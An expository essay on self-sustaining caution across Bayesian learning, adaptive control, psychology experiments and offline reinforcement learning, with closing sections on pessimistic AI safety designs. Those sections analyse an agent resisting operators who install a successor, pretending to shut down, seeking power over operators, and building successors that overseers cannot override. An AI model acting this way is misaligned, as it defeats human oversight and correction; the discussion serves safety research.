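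The theorem therefore implies that no general method can safely correct self-sustaining caution. Such a method would have to make the agent discover any better action it had been avoiding, in every computable world, and in many of those worlds this would destroy or incapacitate the agent. A safer method has to assume something about the world, such as that effects change gradually or that losses are small. Cohen and colleagues note that much of reinforcement learning excludes the danger by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other. They also prove nearly the same result for agents that need to be optimal only on average over time.

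Random exploration can miss an action's effects, and it still exposes the agent to the risk. Exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ is enough to keep testing an action that is always available. But if the action is available only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of trials is $1/2+1/4+1/8+\dots = 1$, so the agent may well never try it. More frequent exploration would test this action but miss ones that are available less often, and it would cause more harm wherever trials are dangerous.

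The remaining option is to give up the guarantee, as an ordinary Bayesian agent does. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action always pays 0.5, and another pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of one half that the change never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, an early trial is worth making. But if the agent tries again at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the change never comes rises to about 99%. A further trial is then worth at most

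$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops trying for good. If the change comes at step 200, it will never know. Cohen and colleagues consider such behaviour reasonable, given what their theorem implies about agents that never stop exploring.

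## Where has self-sustaining avoidance been observed?

Engineers described self-sustaining avoidance in control systems more than fifty years ago, and psychologists have since produced it in laboratory games. Researchers now study a similar problem in reinforcement learners that start out pessimistic because they trained on fixed data. In all three fields, the avoidance is usually less complete than in the running example, where the agent never takes the risky action, so the learner still gets some evidence about what it avoids.

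### Controllers that turn themselves off

An adaptive controller steers a machine while estimating how the machine responds. Suppose the machine's output is 1 unit too low, and an input of size $u$ raises it by $bu$, plus random noise. The controller doesn't know $b$. It has an estimate $\hat b$, and the variance $P$ of that estimate measures its uncertainty. Leaving out the noise, the expected squared error after the input is

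$$(1-\hat b u)^2 + P u^2$$

The second term grows with the input, because a large input does more damage if the estimate is wrong. The total is smallest when

$$u=\frac{\hat b}{\hat b^2+P}$$

The university lecture *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2025) gives the general form of this rule, which engineers call *cautious control*. A controller that did not account for uncertainty would use $1/\hat b$ instead.

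The controller learns about $b$ from the machine's response, and it learns more from a larger input. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, and $b$ itself drifts by a random amount with variance $q$ at every step. The controller's uncertainty then becomes

$$P_{\text{new}}=\frac{P}{1+u^2P}+q$$

With $\hat b = 0.2$, $P = 2$ and $q = 0.1$, different inputs have the following results.

| Controller | Input | Expected squared error | New uncertainty |
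|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 0 | 1 | 2.10 |
| Cautious | 0.10 | 0.98 | 2.06 |
| Cautious, with a minimum input of 1 | 1 | 2.64 | 0.77 |
| Ignores uncertainty | 5 | 50 | 0.14 |

The cautious controller does barely better than no controller, and its uncertainty rises from 2 to 2.06. At the next step, with the same estimate, it uses a slightly smaller input. The controller that ignores uncertainty learns almost everything about $b$ in one step, but its expected loss is enormous.

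Engineers call this shrinking of the input the *turn-off phenomenon*. *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1971) is an early account. Its severity depends on the drift. Under the cautious rule, one step of learning reduces $P$ by less than $u^2P^2$, which is less than $\hat b^2$. In the example, $\hat b^2$ is 0.04 and drift adds 0.1 to $P$ at each step, so $P$ must grow as long as the estimate and the error stay the same. After 100 such steps, $P$ would be about 8 and the input about 0.025.

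If $b$ were constant, the same controller would slowly learn its value, and $P$ would fall below 0.1 within about 60 steps. Ritschel therefore considers cautious control useful for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant, but unsuitable for time-varying systems in general. He adds that turn-off usually occurs when $b$ or the input is small.

This controller minimises expected cost over the next step only, so it behaves like an expected-value agent with a discount factor of 0, not one that follows the worst-case rule. During turn-off, the uncertainty grows because the machine changes while the controller is learning little about it, whereas in the running example the odds between the models stay fixed while the agent keeps to its default.

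### Why turn-off often ends by itself

The cautious input is proportional to the error the controller is meant to correct. In many machines, uncorrected errors build up, as when a boat drifts further off course. If the error in the example grew from 1 to 20, the cautious input would grow from 0.10 to 1.96, and the uncertainty would fall from 2 to 0.33 in one step. An error of about 1.7 is enough for learning to outpace the drift.

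The controller's estimate of $b$ is then accurate enough to correct the error. Once the error is small again, the controller's inputs shrink, its uncertainty grows and the cycle can repeat. An earlier version of the lecture, DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2023), describes turn-off as dampening the input "in periods".

The controller can escape this way only if the error grows while it does nothing. If the error stayed at 1, nothing would make the controller increase its input. Even a growing error doesn't help if the estimate $\hat b$ is exactly 0, because the input is then 0 whatever the error. The running example resembles the constant-error case, since the default keeps yielding 0.6 however long the agent uses it.

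### Dual control and deliberate probing

*Dual control* chooses each input both for its immediate effect and for what the controller will learn from it. According to Ritschel, these aims conflict because good control requires small signals and good estimation requires large ones. In principle, the controller can find the best compromise by working backwards from its last step. The cautious rule is optimal at that step because the controller has no later chance to use new information. At earlier steps, a larger input may be better.

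In the table, probing with an input of 1 gives an expected squared error of 2.64, which is 1.66 more than the cautious input gives. If the controller again faces an error of 1 at the next step, the probe reduces the lowest expected squared error it can achieve there from about 0.97 to about 0.56. The probe therefore lowers the total expected squared error only if the benefit lasts for several steps, and a controller that plans only one step ahead does not account for this benefit.

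The exact solution is rarely practical because the calculation grows rapidly with the number of uncertain quantities and future steps. According to Wittenmark's *Adaptive dual control* (2002), many approximations add some form of active probing to a cautious controller. The simplest sets a minimum size for the input, as in the third row of the table. Ritschel notes that such a limit does not prevent turn-off, but adds disturbance when it happens.

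Another approach rewards the controller for reducing its uncertainty. Suppose we subtract $\rho$ times the ratio of the old variance to the new one (before drift) from the expected cost. The best input is then

$$u=\frac{\hat b}{\hat b^2+(1-\rho)P}$$

With $\rho = 0$ this is the cautious rule, and with $\rho = 1$ it is the rule that ignores uncertainty. In the example, $\rho = 0.9$ gives an input of 0.83. The expected squared error is then 2.08, and the uncertainty falls to 0.94.

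Simulations suggest that probing can do more good than harm. Bar-Shalom (1985), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, summarises four years of work on controllers that probe. In one of the studies, Wenk and Bar-Shalom considered a controller with a finite set of models and a prior over them, much like the agent in the running example. They compared a dual controller with two that learn only passively. One acted as if its current best estimate were true, and the other averaged the inputs that would be best under each model, weighted by the models' probabilities. The dual controller performed significantly better than both. In a later study, another dual controller outperformed the cautious controller in a system with both constant and rapidly varying unknown parameters.

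Bar-Shalom also notes that uncertainty makes the best controller less aggressive in some problems and more aggressive in others. Whether an uncertain controller should hold back therefore depends on what it would learn from its inputs as well as what they might damage. In these studies a bad probe worsens overall performance but the controller can carry on afterwards, so they do not show that probing would be wise where one probe could destroy the machine.

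### The hot stove effect

In organisational research, a similar pattern is known as the *hot stove effect*. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, explored whether the way people and organisations learn could explain why they often seem to dislike risk and resist change, which is usually attributed to their character or culture. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner who pursues options that seem good and avoids those that seem bad corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates.

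Partial avoidance can also bias estimates downward. Suppose an option gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true average is 0. Learners try it once. Those who get 1 try it nine more times, and their final estimate is 0.1 on average. Those who get −1 never try it again and keep an estimate of −1. The average estimate across all learners is −0.45. If those who got −1 tried the option once more, their average estimate would be −0.5, and the average across all learners would be −0.2, which is closer to the true average but still too low.

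Denrell proves that this bias remains even when a learner keeps sampling an option that seems inferior, but less often. He also finds a version of it in Bayesian learners, most of whom underestimate the option's value. Like De Lara's argument about the man and the snake, these results explain how avoidance could arise without a dislike of risk. To find out whether people learn this way, researchers have to control what participants see.

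### Beans that nobody eats

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) describes experiments with a computer game called BeanFest. Players see beans that differ in shape and number of speckles, and decide whether to eat each one. Eating a good bean adds 10 units of energy, and eating a bad one takes 10 away. Players also lose one unit every turn, whether or not they eat. A player who refuses a bean doesn't find out what it would have done.

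In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each. During the game they learned to refuse bad beans but did not become more willing to eat good ones. When asked afterwards which beans were good and which were bad, they were right about 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones.

The second experiment, with 208 students in the final sample, tested whether missing feedback caused this gap. One group learned a bean's effect only by choosing it, while the other also saw what effect each refused bean would have had. The first group again did better with bad beans than with good ones, but the gap disappeared in the second group. If the gap had come from people paying more attention to bad outcomes, the second group should have shown it too. Full feedback did not noticeably improve the students' overall accuracy, so it mainly changed which mistakes they made.

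Full feedback did not remove another bias. Both groups tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad, even when these looked as much like known good beans as like known bad ones. People may therefore avoid unfamiliar things partly for reasons unrelated to the feedback loop.

Two further experiments changed how often players took a chance.

- In the third, some students played to gain points and solved mazes in which an animal looks for food. Others played to avoid losing points and solved mazes in which an animal escapes from a predator. The first group chose 69% of the beans and the second 56%.
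- In the fourth, good beans were worth 10 points and bad ones cost 2, or the other way round. Students chose 73% of the beans when the gains were larger and 63% when the losses were larger.

In both cases the group that took more chances had a smaller gap between good and bad beans, but still had one. Statistical analysis suggested that the difference in how often players chose beans accounted for the difference in the gap. In the fourth experiment, a larger possible loss made people explore less and so learn less about the good options, which is similar to the effect of payoffs in the running example.

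### What happens to false warnings

The fifth experiment is closest to the problem of a cautious agent with a false model. Before playing, 75 students read notes that supposedly came from earlier players. Some notes warned that round beans with few speckles were bad, and others said they were good. The advice was true for some students and false for others.

Students falsely told that the beans were good soon tried them. By the fourth time such a bean appeared, they were avoiding it as often as students who had been correctly warned. Students falsely told that the beans were bad mostly refused them throughout the game, and many still believed the warning at the end. They classified the beans much less accurately than any other group. Among students for whom the beans were in fact good, the number of times they had eaten one had a correlation of 0.89 with their accuracy in the test.

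Was it unreasonable to refuse? Beans of this kind appeared 15 times. Suppose a player could try one bean, learn whether all such beans were good, and eat the rest if they were. If the warning was false with probability $p$, the player would gain up to 150 units with probability $p$ and lose 10 otherwise. Ignoring the upper limit on energy, the trial is worth making when

$$150p \ge 10(1-p),\quad\text{that is,}\quad p\ge 0.0625$$

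A player who gave the warning even a 7% chance of being false had reason to try one bean. But players did not know how often these beans would appear, and two earlier players had apparently vouched for the warning. The experiment doesn't show whether those who refused trusted the warning too much or had too little interest in learning.

In an earlier version of this experiment, milder advice from only one supposed player had no overall effect. Only the students who followed the advice the first two times it applied, about half of them, showed the same pattern as the students in the later experiment. A false warning therefore has to be convincing enough to stop people from testing it. Even in the later experiment, a minority ignored the warning and found out that the beans were good.

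BeanFest gives good evidence that false beliefs last longer when they lead to avoidance, which is one part of the loop. It gives less evidence about how long they last, because most of the games had only about a hundred decisions. The players also may not have held several models and acted on the most pessimistic one. Many may simply have believed that a good bean was bad, which is enough to sustain avoidance.

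### Traps without bad luck

The hot stove effect usually starts with an unlucky result. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) examine how learners can also get stuck by paying attention to too few features, even when outcomes involve no chance.

Suppose that objects are blue or red and square or round, and that all four kinds are equally common. The payoff is −1 for approaching a blue square, 1 for approaching any other object, and 0 for avoiding an object. After meeting a few blue squares, someone who attends only to colour decides to avoid everything blue. From then on, they approach only red objects, which always have the payoff they expect, so they never discover that round blue objects are good. Their average payoff is 0.5 per object, although avoiding only blue squares would give them 0.75.

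Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied this trap in computer simulations and a series of experiments. People kept falling into it despite several changes to the task that should have helped them. Most behaved as if only one feature mattered when they saw the outcomes of only the options they chose, but most took both features into account when they saw the outcomes of every option. As in BeanFest, information about avoided options removed the bias.

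In the running example, the agent still considers the benign model, even though it acts on the harmful one. But someone who attends only to colour may not have a model in which shape matters, so the objects they approach give them no reason to doubt their rule, and they no longer see any disagreement that might make them look for more evidence.

Exploring can help people escape self-sustaining avoidance. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports three studies using a task with a learning trap, in which seeking immediate reward and avoiding losses could lead to false conclusions. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the task better. Because exploring could also bring greater losses, the children did not necessarily earn more than adults.

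### Does dislike of ambiguity reduce exploration?

These experiments do not establish why people stop trying something. They might expect it to be bad, or they might dislike not knowing its probabilities. Anderson (2012) used bandit problems to test the second explanation. His theorem implies that people who dislike ambiguity may experiment little and still pay more than others to remove it. People who failed to see why information is useful would have no reason to pay more, so measuring both how much people experiment and how much they would pay can help to distinguish this failure from a dislike of ambiguity.

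University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application* describes a task for this purpose. Participants repeatedly choose between two arms. They know the type of distribution each arm's average payoff comes from, but have to learn the actual averages by choosing. They can keep using the arm that has paid better so far or learn more about the one they have tried less often.

*Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment* provides more direct evidence. The study first measured participants' attitudes to risk, where probabilities are known, and to ambiguity, where they are not. The same people later returned to play a game in which they could use what they already knew or explore further. Attitudes to ambiguity predicted how they played, but attitudes to risk did not. The game did not require players to revise probabilities by Bayes' rule, so the result is less likely to reflect differences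 in mathematical skill.

This supports the idea that ambiguity matters separately from risk when people decide whether to explore. But it is a correlation between two sets of choices, and it does not show that anyone kept avoiding a better option because of their attitude to ambiguity. The BeanFest experiments show false beliefs persisting but did not measure attitudes to ambiguity. An experiment connecting the two would have to measure those attitudes first and then see who keeps avoiding an option that is in fact better.

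### Reinforcement learners that start out pessimistic

Many reinforcement learners first train *offline*, on a fixed set of recorded data, and can't try anything new during this stage. They might overestimate an action that rarely appears in the data, so designers often make learners pessimistic. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value, with larger penalties for actions that are rarer in the data. The learner therefore avoids poorly covered parts of the world, even if they are very good.

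For instance, suppose a common action has an estimated value of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.02, while a rare action has an estimated value of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5. Subtracting the penalties leaves 0.58 and 0.40, so the learner chooses the common action. This is sensible while it can't collect more data. If the learner later goes *online*, meaning it starts to act in the world, but keeps the same rule and never acts at random, it will keep choosing the common action, so the penalty for the rare action will never shrink.

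In practice, online training usually changes both the learner's value estimates and its behaviour, so avoidance seldom sustains itself this completely. But moving from offline to online training has long been difficult. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) reports that early methods that continued training directly were often too conservative and needed a lot of new data. Later methods adjusted the scale of the value estimates, gradually relaxed the limits on the learner's behaviour, or mixed old and new data.

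*Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) re-estimated the values before online training to remove their pessimism. It still needed to constrain the learner afterwards, because situations missing from the data could otherwise make training unstable.

The accuracy of the estimates also seems to matter. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) found that learners improved more online when their estimated values were closer to the returns they received, and that overly pessimistic estimates hurt performance. But pessimism does not always lead to avoidance. If training had pushed the estimate for a familiar action worth 0.6 down to 0.1, a new action worth 0.3 would look like an improvement as soon as the learner tried it, and the learner might then give up the better action.

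### Starting again with a new critic

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, asked whether learners should keep their old value estimates. Their learners have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how good those actions are. Li and colleagues trained the actor offline to imitate the recorded behaviour, but did not train a critic offline. Before going online, they gave the learner a new critic and trained it on the old data for only 0.5% of all training steps.

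Li and colleagues compared methods that contain no explicit penalty for uncertain actions. They argue that the critics become pessimistic anyway, because most recorded attempts were poor or failed. Suppose only 5% of the recorded attempts from a position succeeded, and success is worth 1. A critic that learns how well those attempts went will value the position at about 0.05, even if a skilled policy could succeed there 90% of the time. It then passes this low value back to the positions that lead there.

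On a task that involves moving three cubes, the offline-trained critic's estimates stayed low during online training, while a new critic's estimates rose quickly. Across five groups of simulated manipulation tasks, learners with a new critic did about as well as or better than the usual learners. On one puzzle, one method's success rate was about 0.7 with a new critic and less than 0.4 with its old one. On three other robot tasks, most methods performed about equally well with either critic.

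The low estimates are limited evidence of lasting pessimism, because a critic should give low values to a policy that often fails. The learners with new critics performed better, which may explain part of the difference. To test the estimates more directly, Li and colleagues built a grid world with 16 positions, where they could calculate the true values. The old critic's errors remained larger throughout online training. However, they had deliberately made the recorded data misleading, so the result shows that an inherited bias can persist, but not how often it does in practice.

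The new critic learned from the same old data during its warm-up, which suggests that the problem lies partly in how long the old critic trained on those data. A new critic helps because a neural network's estimates depend on how it was trained, as well as on what the data support. In the running example, by contrast, an agent that discarded its beliefs and recalculated them from the same prior and history would get the same odds.

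### Keeping optimistic and pessimistic policies

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives clearer evidence on when pessimism helps. Its learners use a model of the world to predict the reward $\hat r$ of an action and the uncertainty $u$ of that prediction. Many such learners maximise

$$\hat r-\lambda u$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes them more pessimistic. If the predicted reward is 0.9 and the uncertainty is 0.5, the action beats a certain reward of 0.6 only when $\lambda$ is below 0.6.

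The researchers trained policies with different balances between predicted reward and uncertainty, then tested them online. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task was the same as in training, but the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards had been changed. They found the same reversal in four controlled settings that varied in task and data quality. A level of pessimism chosen for the old data can therefore make a learner perform worse when its environment changes. Similarly, caution suits a controller better when the parameters of the machine it controls are constant than when they keep drifting.

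Their remedy is to keep a pool of policies and choose among them online. At each step, a selection rule estimates how much reward each policy will bring in the current state and adds a bonus for policies it has seldom used in similar states. In the simplest case, the bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ uses, so an untried policy gets ten times the bonus of one used 99 times. A promising policy is therefore unlikely to remain untested just because the learner has avoided it. The method had the best average results on a standard set of simulated control tasks, whether the task stayed the same or changed.

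The remedy works by making the learner optimistic about its own untested policies, which is the opposite of what the worst-case rule would do. In these simulations, a learner that chooses badly loses some reward and can try again. But in the irreversible version of the running example, a bonus large enough to make the agent choose the risky policy even once would expose it to permanent loss.

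## Is self-sustaining caution a safeguard or a loss, and would the agent keep it?

A bonus for untested policies ends avoidance whether or not the avoidance was protecting the agent. Economists who study self-sustaining avoidance usually call it a trap or a bias. Some AI researchers want it and design agents whose doubts about unfamiliar actions never go away.

### The case for lasting doubt

Suppose a designer wants an AI never to lie, and punishes every lie in its training data. Those data fit both a model in which every lie is punished and a model in which only lies that people recognise are punished. The models disagree only about lies that nobody would catch, so the agent could find out which model is right only by telling such a lie. A worst-case agent never tells one while it keeps both models in its plausible set.

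Michael Cohen uses this example in *Safety cases for Pessimism*, which describes a way to train such an agent. An "adversary" learns a world model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still predicting the recorded observations and rewards almost as well as the best model does. The agent then trains inside this model, where it can try new kinds of lie and learn that they are punished. The argument holds even if the second model is more probable, because the adversary picks the first. Cohen offers this as a template for a safety argument. It assumes that training works as intended, and his proofs cover only an idealised agent.

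*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* gives a broader reason to doubt whatever is new. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent may rely on a wrong model of the world and harm itself, or the reward may no longer match what the designers want, and the agent may harm others while earning a high reward. Lasting doubt guards against both dangers without anyone having to list them beforehand. If a simple unprecedented event happens, a mentor takes over at once and can shut the agent down.

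This protection matters more as irreversible risks accumulate. If an agent took ten unfamiliar actions, each with an independent 10% chance of being a trap, it would avoid every trap with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

### What a false alarm costs

In the running example, a false alarm makes the agent lose 0.4 per step forever. After two steps it has lost 0.8, more than the 0.6 it would lose from a bad trial in the recoverable version.

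In the irreversible version, caution raises the agent's own average reward only if more than 40% of such alarms are true, and the agent estimates that 10% are. But if the risky action would also do other people harm worth 3 a step, heeding a true alarm would save 3.6 a step in total. Caution would then break even at 10%, because $0.1\times3.6 = 0.9\times0.4$. The case for caution is therefore strongest where the reward leaves out or understates the harm.

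Caution also keeps an agent on a bad default. A worst-case agent sticks to a default with a reward of 0.05 as firmly as one with a reward of 0.6, although a false alarm loses it 0.95 in reward per step when the default gives only 0.05. If the default harms people in a way that doesn't affect the reward, the agent has no reason to reconsider it.

In an article from his university, Bocconi, Pierpaolo Battigalli applies the same reasoning to governments. Policy makers learn the risks of only the policies they use. If they dislike ambiguity, or want votes from people who do, they tend to be conservative. According to the article, greater aversion to ambiguity also makes it harder for a small change in incentives, such as a new tax, to dislodge an established choice. The size of this effect can be calculated with the smooth ambiguity criterion. Suppose a tax is deducted from the default's reward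 of 0.6, and the agent cares only about the current step. With an aversion of $\alpha = 5$, the agent leaves the default once the tax exceeds about 0.15. The threshold rises to 0.37 with $\alpha = 10$ and to 0.6 for a worst-case agent.

Some losses are harder to measure because nobody knows what the agent could have achieved. Aram Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a result requiring more skill than any mentor has would be unprecedented, so their Golden Handcuffs agent may never achieve it. More capable or adventurous mentors could help, if someone can show that they are safe.

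### When every action looks dangerous

In a large set of models, at least one may predict disaster for each action, even the default. Cohen accepts in *Safety cases for Pessimism* that an agent in this position can't act. Strictly, whether it can act depends on its decision rule. A guardrail that blocks any action for which some model predicts disaster would block every action. The worst-case rule still selects the action whose worst case is least bad, but if every worst case has a value of 0, Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor.

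Cohen's main reply is that training data limit what the adversary can claim. If an action has often turned out well, a model that predicts it will usually end badly fits the data poorly, so the agent stops considering that model. He also cites the proof that a pessimistic agent with a mentor eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

This reply leaves a gap, because a model can agree that the default was safe for 1,000 steps and still predict ruin at step 1,001. No record contradicts that model, so only a low prior weight can keep it out of the plausible set. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* shows how a prior over programs limits the problem. Its measure of novelty is the probability that a random program, reading the agent's history from the start, stops at the current step. A program can stop only once, so these probabilities add up to less than 1 over the agent's whole life.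 The agent must defer to a mentor whenever the probability reaches a threshold, which falls as the imagined loss $L$ grows. If the threshold is 0.001, this kind of novelty can force the agent to defer on fewer than 1,000 steps in total. Some of those steps would look arbitrary. With a large enough $L$, for example, the agent would defer at step 1,048,576 only because a short program can count to $2^{20}$.

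Data and a mentor can therefore prevent total paralysis, but they don't free the agent to take actions that neither covers. A designer who wants protection from unspecified harms would not want the agent to take those actions.

One of Cohen's two suggestions for reducing what the agent loses through caution is to make it pessimistic only about certain questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and neutral about risk otherwise. The agent could then ignore theories not worth heeding, such as Cohen's example that God might hate people who take ferries on Tuesdays. But somebody has to choose the questions, so the agent loses its protection against harms that nobody thought of.

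His other suggestion is to find training methods that force misleading models to be more complicated. A true warning would then rank higher, so even a less pessimistic agent would heed it. Suppose the warning about lying takes 5 extra bits to describe and the ferry theory takes 20. If each bit halves a model's prior weight, the warning starts with 1/32 of the true model's weight and the ferry theory with about one millionth. A cutoff at 1/100 of the true model's weight keeps the warning and drops the ferry theory. This works only if real dangers are simpler to describe than silly ones, and some real dangers may take far more than 20 bits.

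Cohen argues that an agent too pessimistic to be useful would be a "graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one". That seems fair for an agent that answers questions. But if the agent is driving a car or halfway through an operation, stopping can do serious harm.

### Would the agent make itself less cautious?

An agent that can rewrite its own program or build a successor could remove its caution. The running example suggests when it would want to. The figures below are calculated from that example and are not a published result. The calculation uses a discount factor of 0.9 and assumes that the agent correctly predicts how each successor would behave and judges that behavior by the agent's own current models, so a successor is worth as much as the policy it would follow.

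| Successor | Value if benign | Value if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the present agent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tries the risky action now (recoverable) | 1 | 0.54 | 0.954 |
| Waits ten steps, then tries (recoverable) | 0.74 | 0.579 | 0.723 |
| Tries the risky action now (irreversible) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| First runs a harmless, conclusive test that costs 0.1 once | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

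A worst-case agent refuses every change, because every other successor has a worst case below 0.6. In the recoverable version, it compares 0.54 with 0.6. Leaving the trial to a successor doesn't make it safer. An agent that follows the unanimity rule also refuses, because every change is worse under the harmful model. An expected-value agent would accept any of these successors, but it doesn't need one, since it would try the action itself.

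The two cautious agents may behave differently if the operators, rather than the agents themselves, are about to install the successor that tries the risky action now. In the recoverable version, the worst-case agent would give up a single reward of almost 0.6 to stop them. In the irreversible version, it would give up almost everything it expects to earn. If the unanimity agent treats the planned replacement as the status quo, it does not interfere, because the replacement does better under the benign model. The worst-case agent may not interfere either if it has never resisted its operators and a plausible model predicts that doing so would end badly.

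### How caution can be lost in a successor

The agent may misjudge what a successor would do. Suppose it builds a faster version of itself with a cutoff $\beta$ of 0.85 instead of 0.95. The harmful model then drops out of the plausible set, and the successor takes the risky action even though the odds are still 9 to 1. The original would refuse this design if it foresaw the result. But if it compared the two versions only on familiar decisions, it would find no difference. A different prior or a smaller class of models could end the caution in the same way.

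*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* leaves a related problem open. Its agent plans as if no mentor would take over, so it has little reason to build a successor that mentors can override. A mentor who later takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. The theorem on unprecedented events might rule out the agent building its first successor, but only if a short program can recognise a successor. The protection would also weaken if mentors had often built similar systems.

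Ebtekar and Cohen compare their design with a proposal for an agent that reasons as if its off switch did nothing. Such an agent would not spend resources on the switch. But if it learned that its operators would scrap it should the switch fail, it might pretend to shut down. Pretending would put its reward at risk, so it might try to persuade the operators or gain power over them. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because its override responds to the agent's own expectations instead of an outside signal.

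Greater ability could also let an agent run safe tests with little loss of reward. But the last row of the table shows that a worst-case agent refuses even a harmless test if it must give up any reward to run it. Under the harmful model, the test only confirms that the default is best, so the agent gains nothing in return. If the agent's lowest probability for the benign model is 0.05 instead of 0, the test adds $0.05\times0.4 = 0.02$ to the worst case. The agent would then give up as much as 0.2 once to run the test, but it would still refuse a real trial.

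Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguishes what the information from such a test is worth to an agent that follows a particular rule from what it would be worth to an expected-value agent with each of the priors in the set. Over a single step of the running example, learning the truth beforehand is worth 0 to a worst-case agent and between 0 and 0.24 to an expected-value agent, depending on the prior. The value peaks at 0.24 when the prior gives the benign model a probability of 0.6. A worst-case agent's lack of interest in a test is therefore poor evidence that the test isn't worth running.

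### Paying not to know

A free test can't hurt the agent in the running example, but in other cases a worst-case agent would pay to avoid free evidence. An expected-value agent never would, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent that sees the evidence can choose the best action for each result, while an agent that doesn't see it must choose one action for all of them. Let $f(a,k)$ be the expected payoff of action $a$ after result $k$, multiplied by the probability of $k$. Then

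$$\sum_k \max_a f(a,k)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_k f(a,k)$$

The left-hand side is the value of choosing after the evidence, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing without it.

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows how this can fail for an agent with a set of priors. Urns X and Y hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and the rest are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is one half however the marbles are divided, so the bet's expected value is $0.5\times3-0.5\times1 = 1$, and a worst-case agent accepts it.

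Suppose the agent can first learn which urn the coin toss selected. If it was X, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because X may hold no black marbles or all ten. The bet's worst case is now −1, so the agent refuses it and gets 0. The same happens if it was Y. An agent that foresees this would pay any amount below 1 not to learn which urn it was.

Statisticians call it *dilation* when evidence widens a range of probabilities in this way. Here the evidence creates the agent's caution instead of ending it. Bradley and Steele cite Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008), among others, for similar cases.

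Bradley and Steele also compare the agent to a committee that decides by the worst-case rule. One member is sure X holds all the black marbles, and another is sure Y does. Each would like to learn which urn it is if she could then decide alone, because she would bet only on her own urn and expect $0.5\times3 = 1.5$. But both know the committee will refuse the bet once it learns the urn, so both prefer not to find out.

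### Can a cautious agent avoid paying for ignorance?

One solution, which Bradley and Steele favour, is to replace the worst-case rule with one that excludes an option only if another is better under every prior. They prove that this rule always permits an agent to accept free evidence, though it sometimes also permits paying to avoid it. They argue that no plausible rule for sets of priors does better.

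Their rule resembles Bewley's without the assumption of inertia, and adding inertia brings the problem back. Suppose the agent's status quo is not to bet. Before it learns the urn, the bet is better than not betting under every prior, so the agent accepts. Afterwards the bet is no longer better under every prior, so the agent declines. Whichever prior is right, the agent initially expects a payoff of 1 without the evidence and 0 with it, so it too would pay to remain ignorant.

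Another solution is to choose a plan in advance and keep to it. Iskandar proves that perfect information then never has a negative value under the worst-case rule. The same holds for partial information if the plan can ignore it. In the urn example, the best plan is to bet no matter which urn the coin chose, which is worth 1. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern likewise argue that someone with a set of priors is sometimes better off ignoring relevant information. But a worst-case agent that has learned the urn will want to abandon the plan, so it needs some way to bind itself.

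Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, examines when it is reasonable to apply the worst-case rule after seeing the data. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a regulator must decide whether always to approve a policy or always to reject it. The policy's effect in a study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. Its effect in the target population may differ from the study effect by up to 1, but the regulator is sure that the target effect is 0 on average. Before seeing any data, the regulator therefore values approval at 0, the same as rejection.

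Suppose the data will reveal the effect in the study population. After a bad result, the worst possible effect in the target population is −3, and after a good result it is 1. These average −1, so approval now looks worse than rejection. But the overall average is 0, so if the effect averages −3 after a bad result, it must average 3 after a good one. The regulator takes the worst case separately for each result, and so combines two assumptions that can't both be true.

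Lim proves that this inconsistency disappears exactly when the regulator has a single probability for each group of observationally equivalent possibilities, and doubts within one group place no limits on doubts within another. More informative evidence is then at least as valuable as less informative evidence. The urn example fails the second condition, because any black marble missing from X must be in Y. If the contents of the two urns were unrelated, the bet would have a worst case of −1 from the start. The agent would refuse it with or without the evidence, and would have no reason to avoid learning which urn was used.

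This inconsistency can also give a worst-case agent a reason to remove its own caution. Suppose the agent in the urn example can't avoid learning which urn the coin chose. Beforehand, it values its own future choice at 0, because it knows it will refuse the bet. It values a successor that always bets at 1, so it would pay any amount below 1 to be replaced by that successor.
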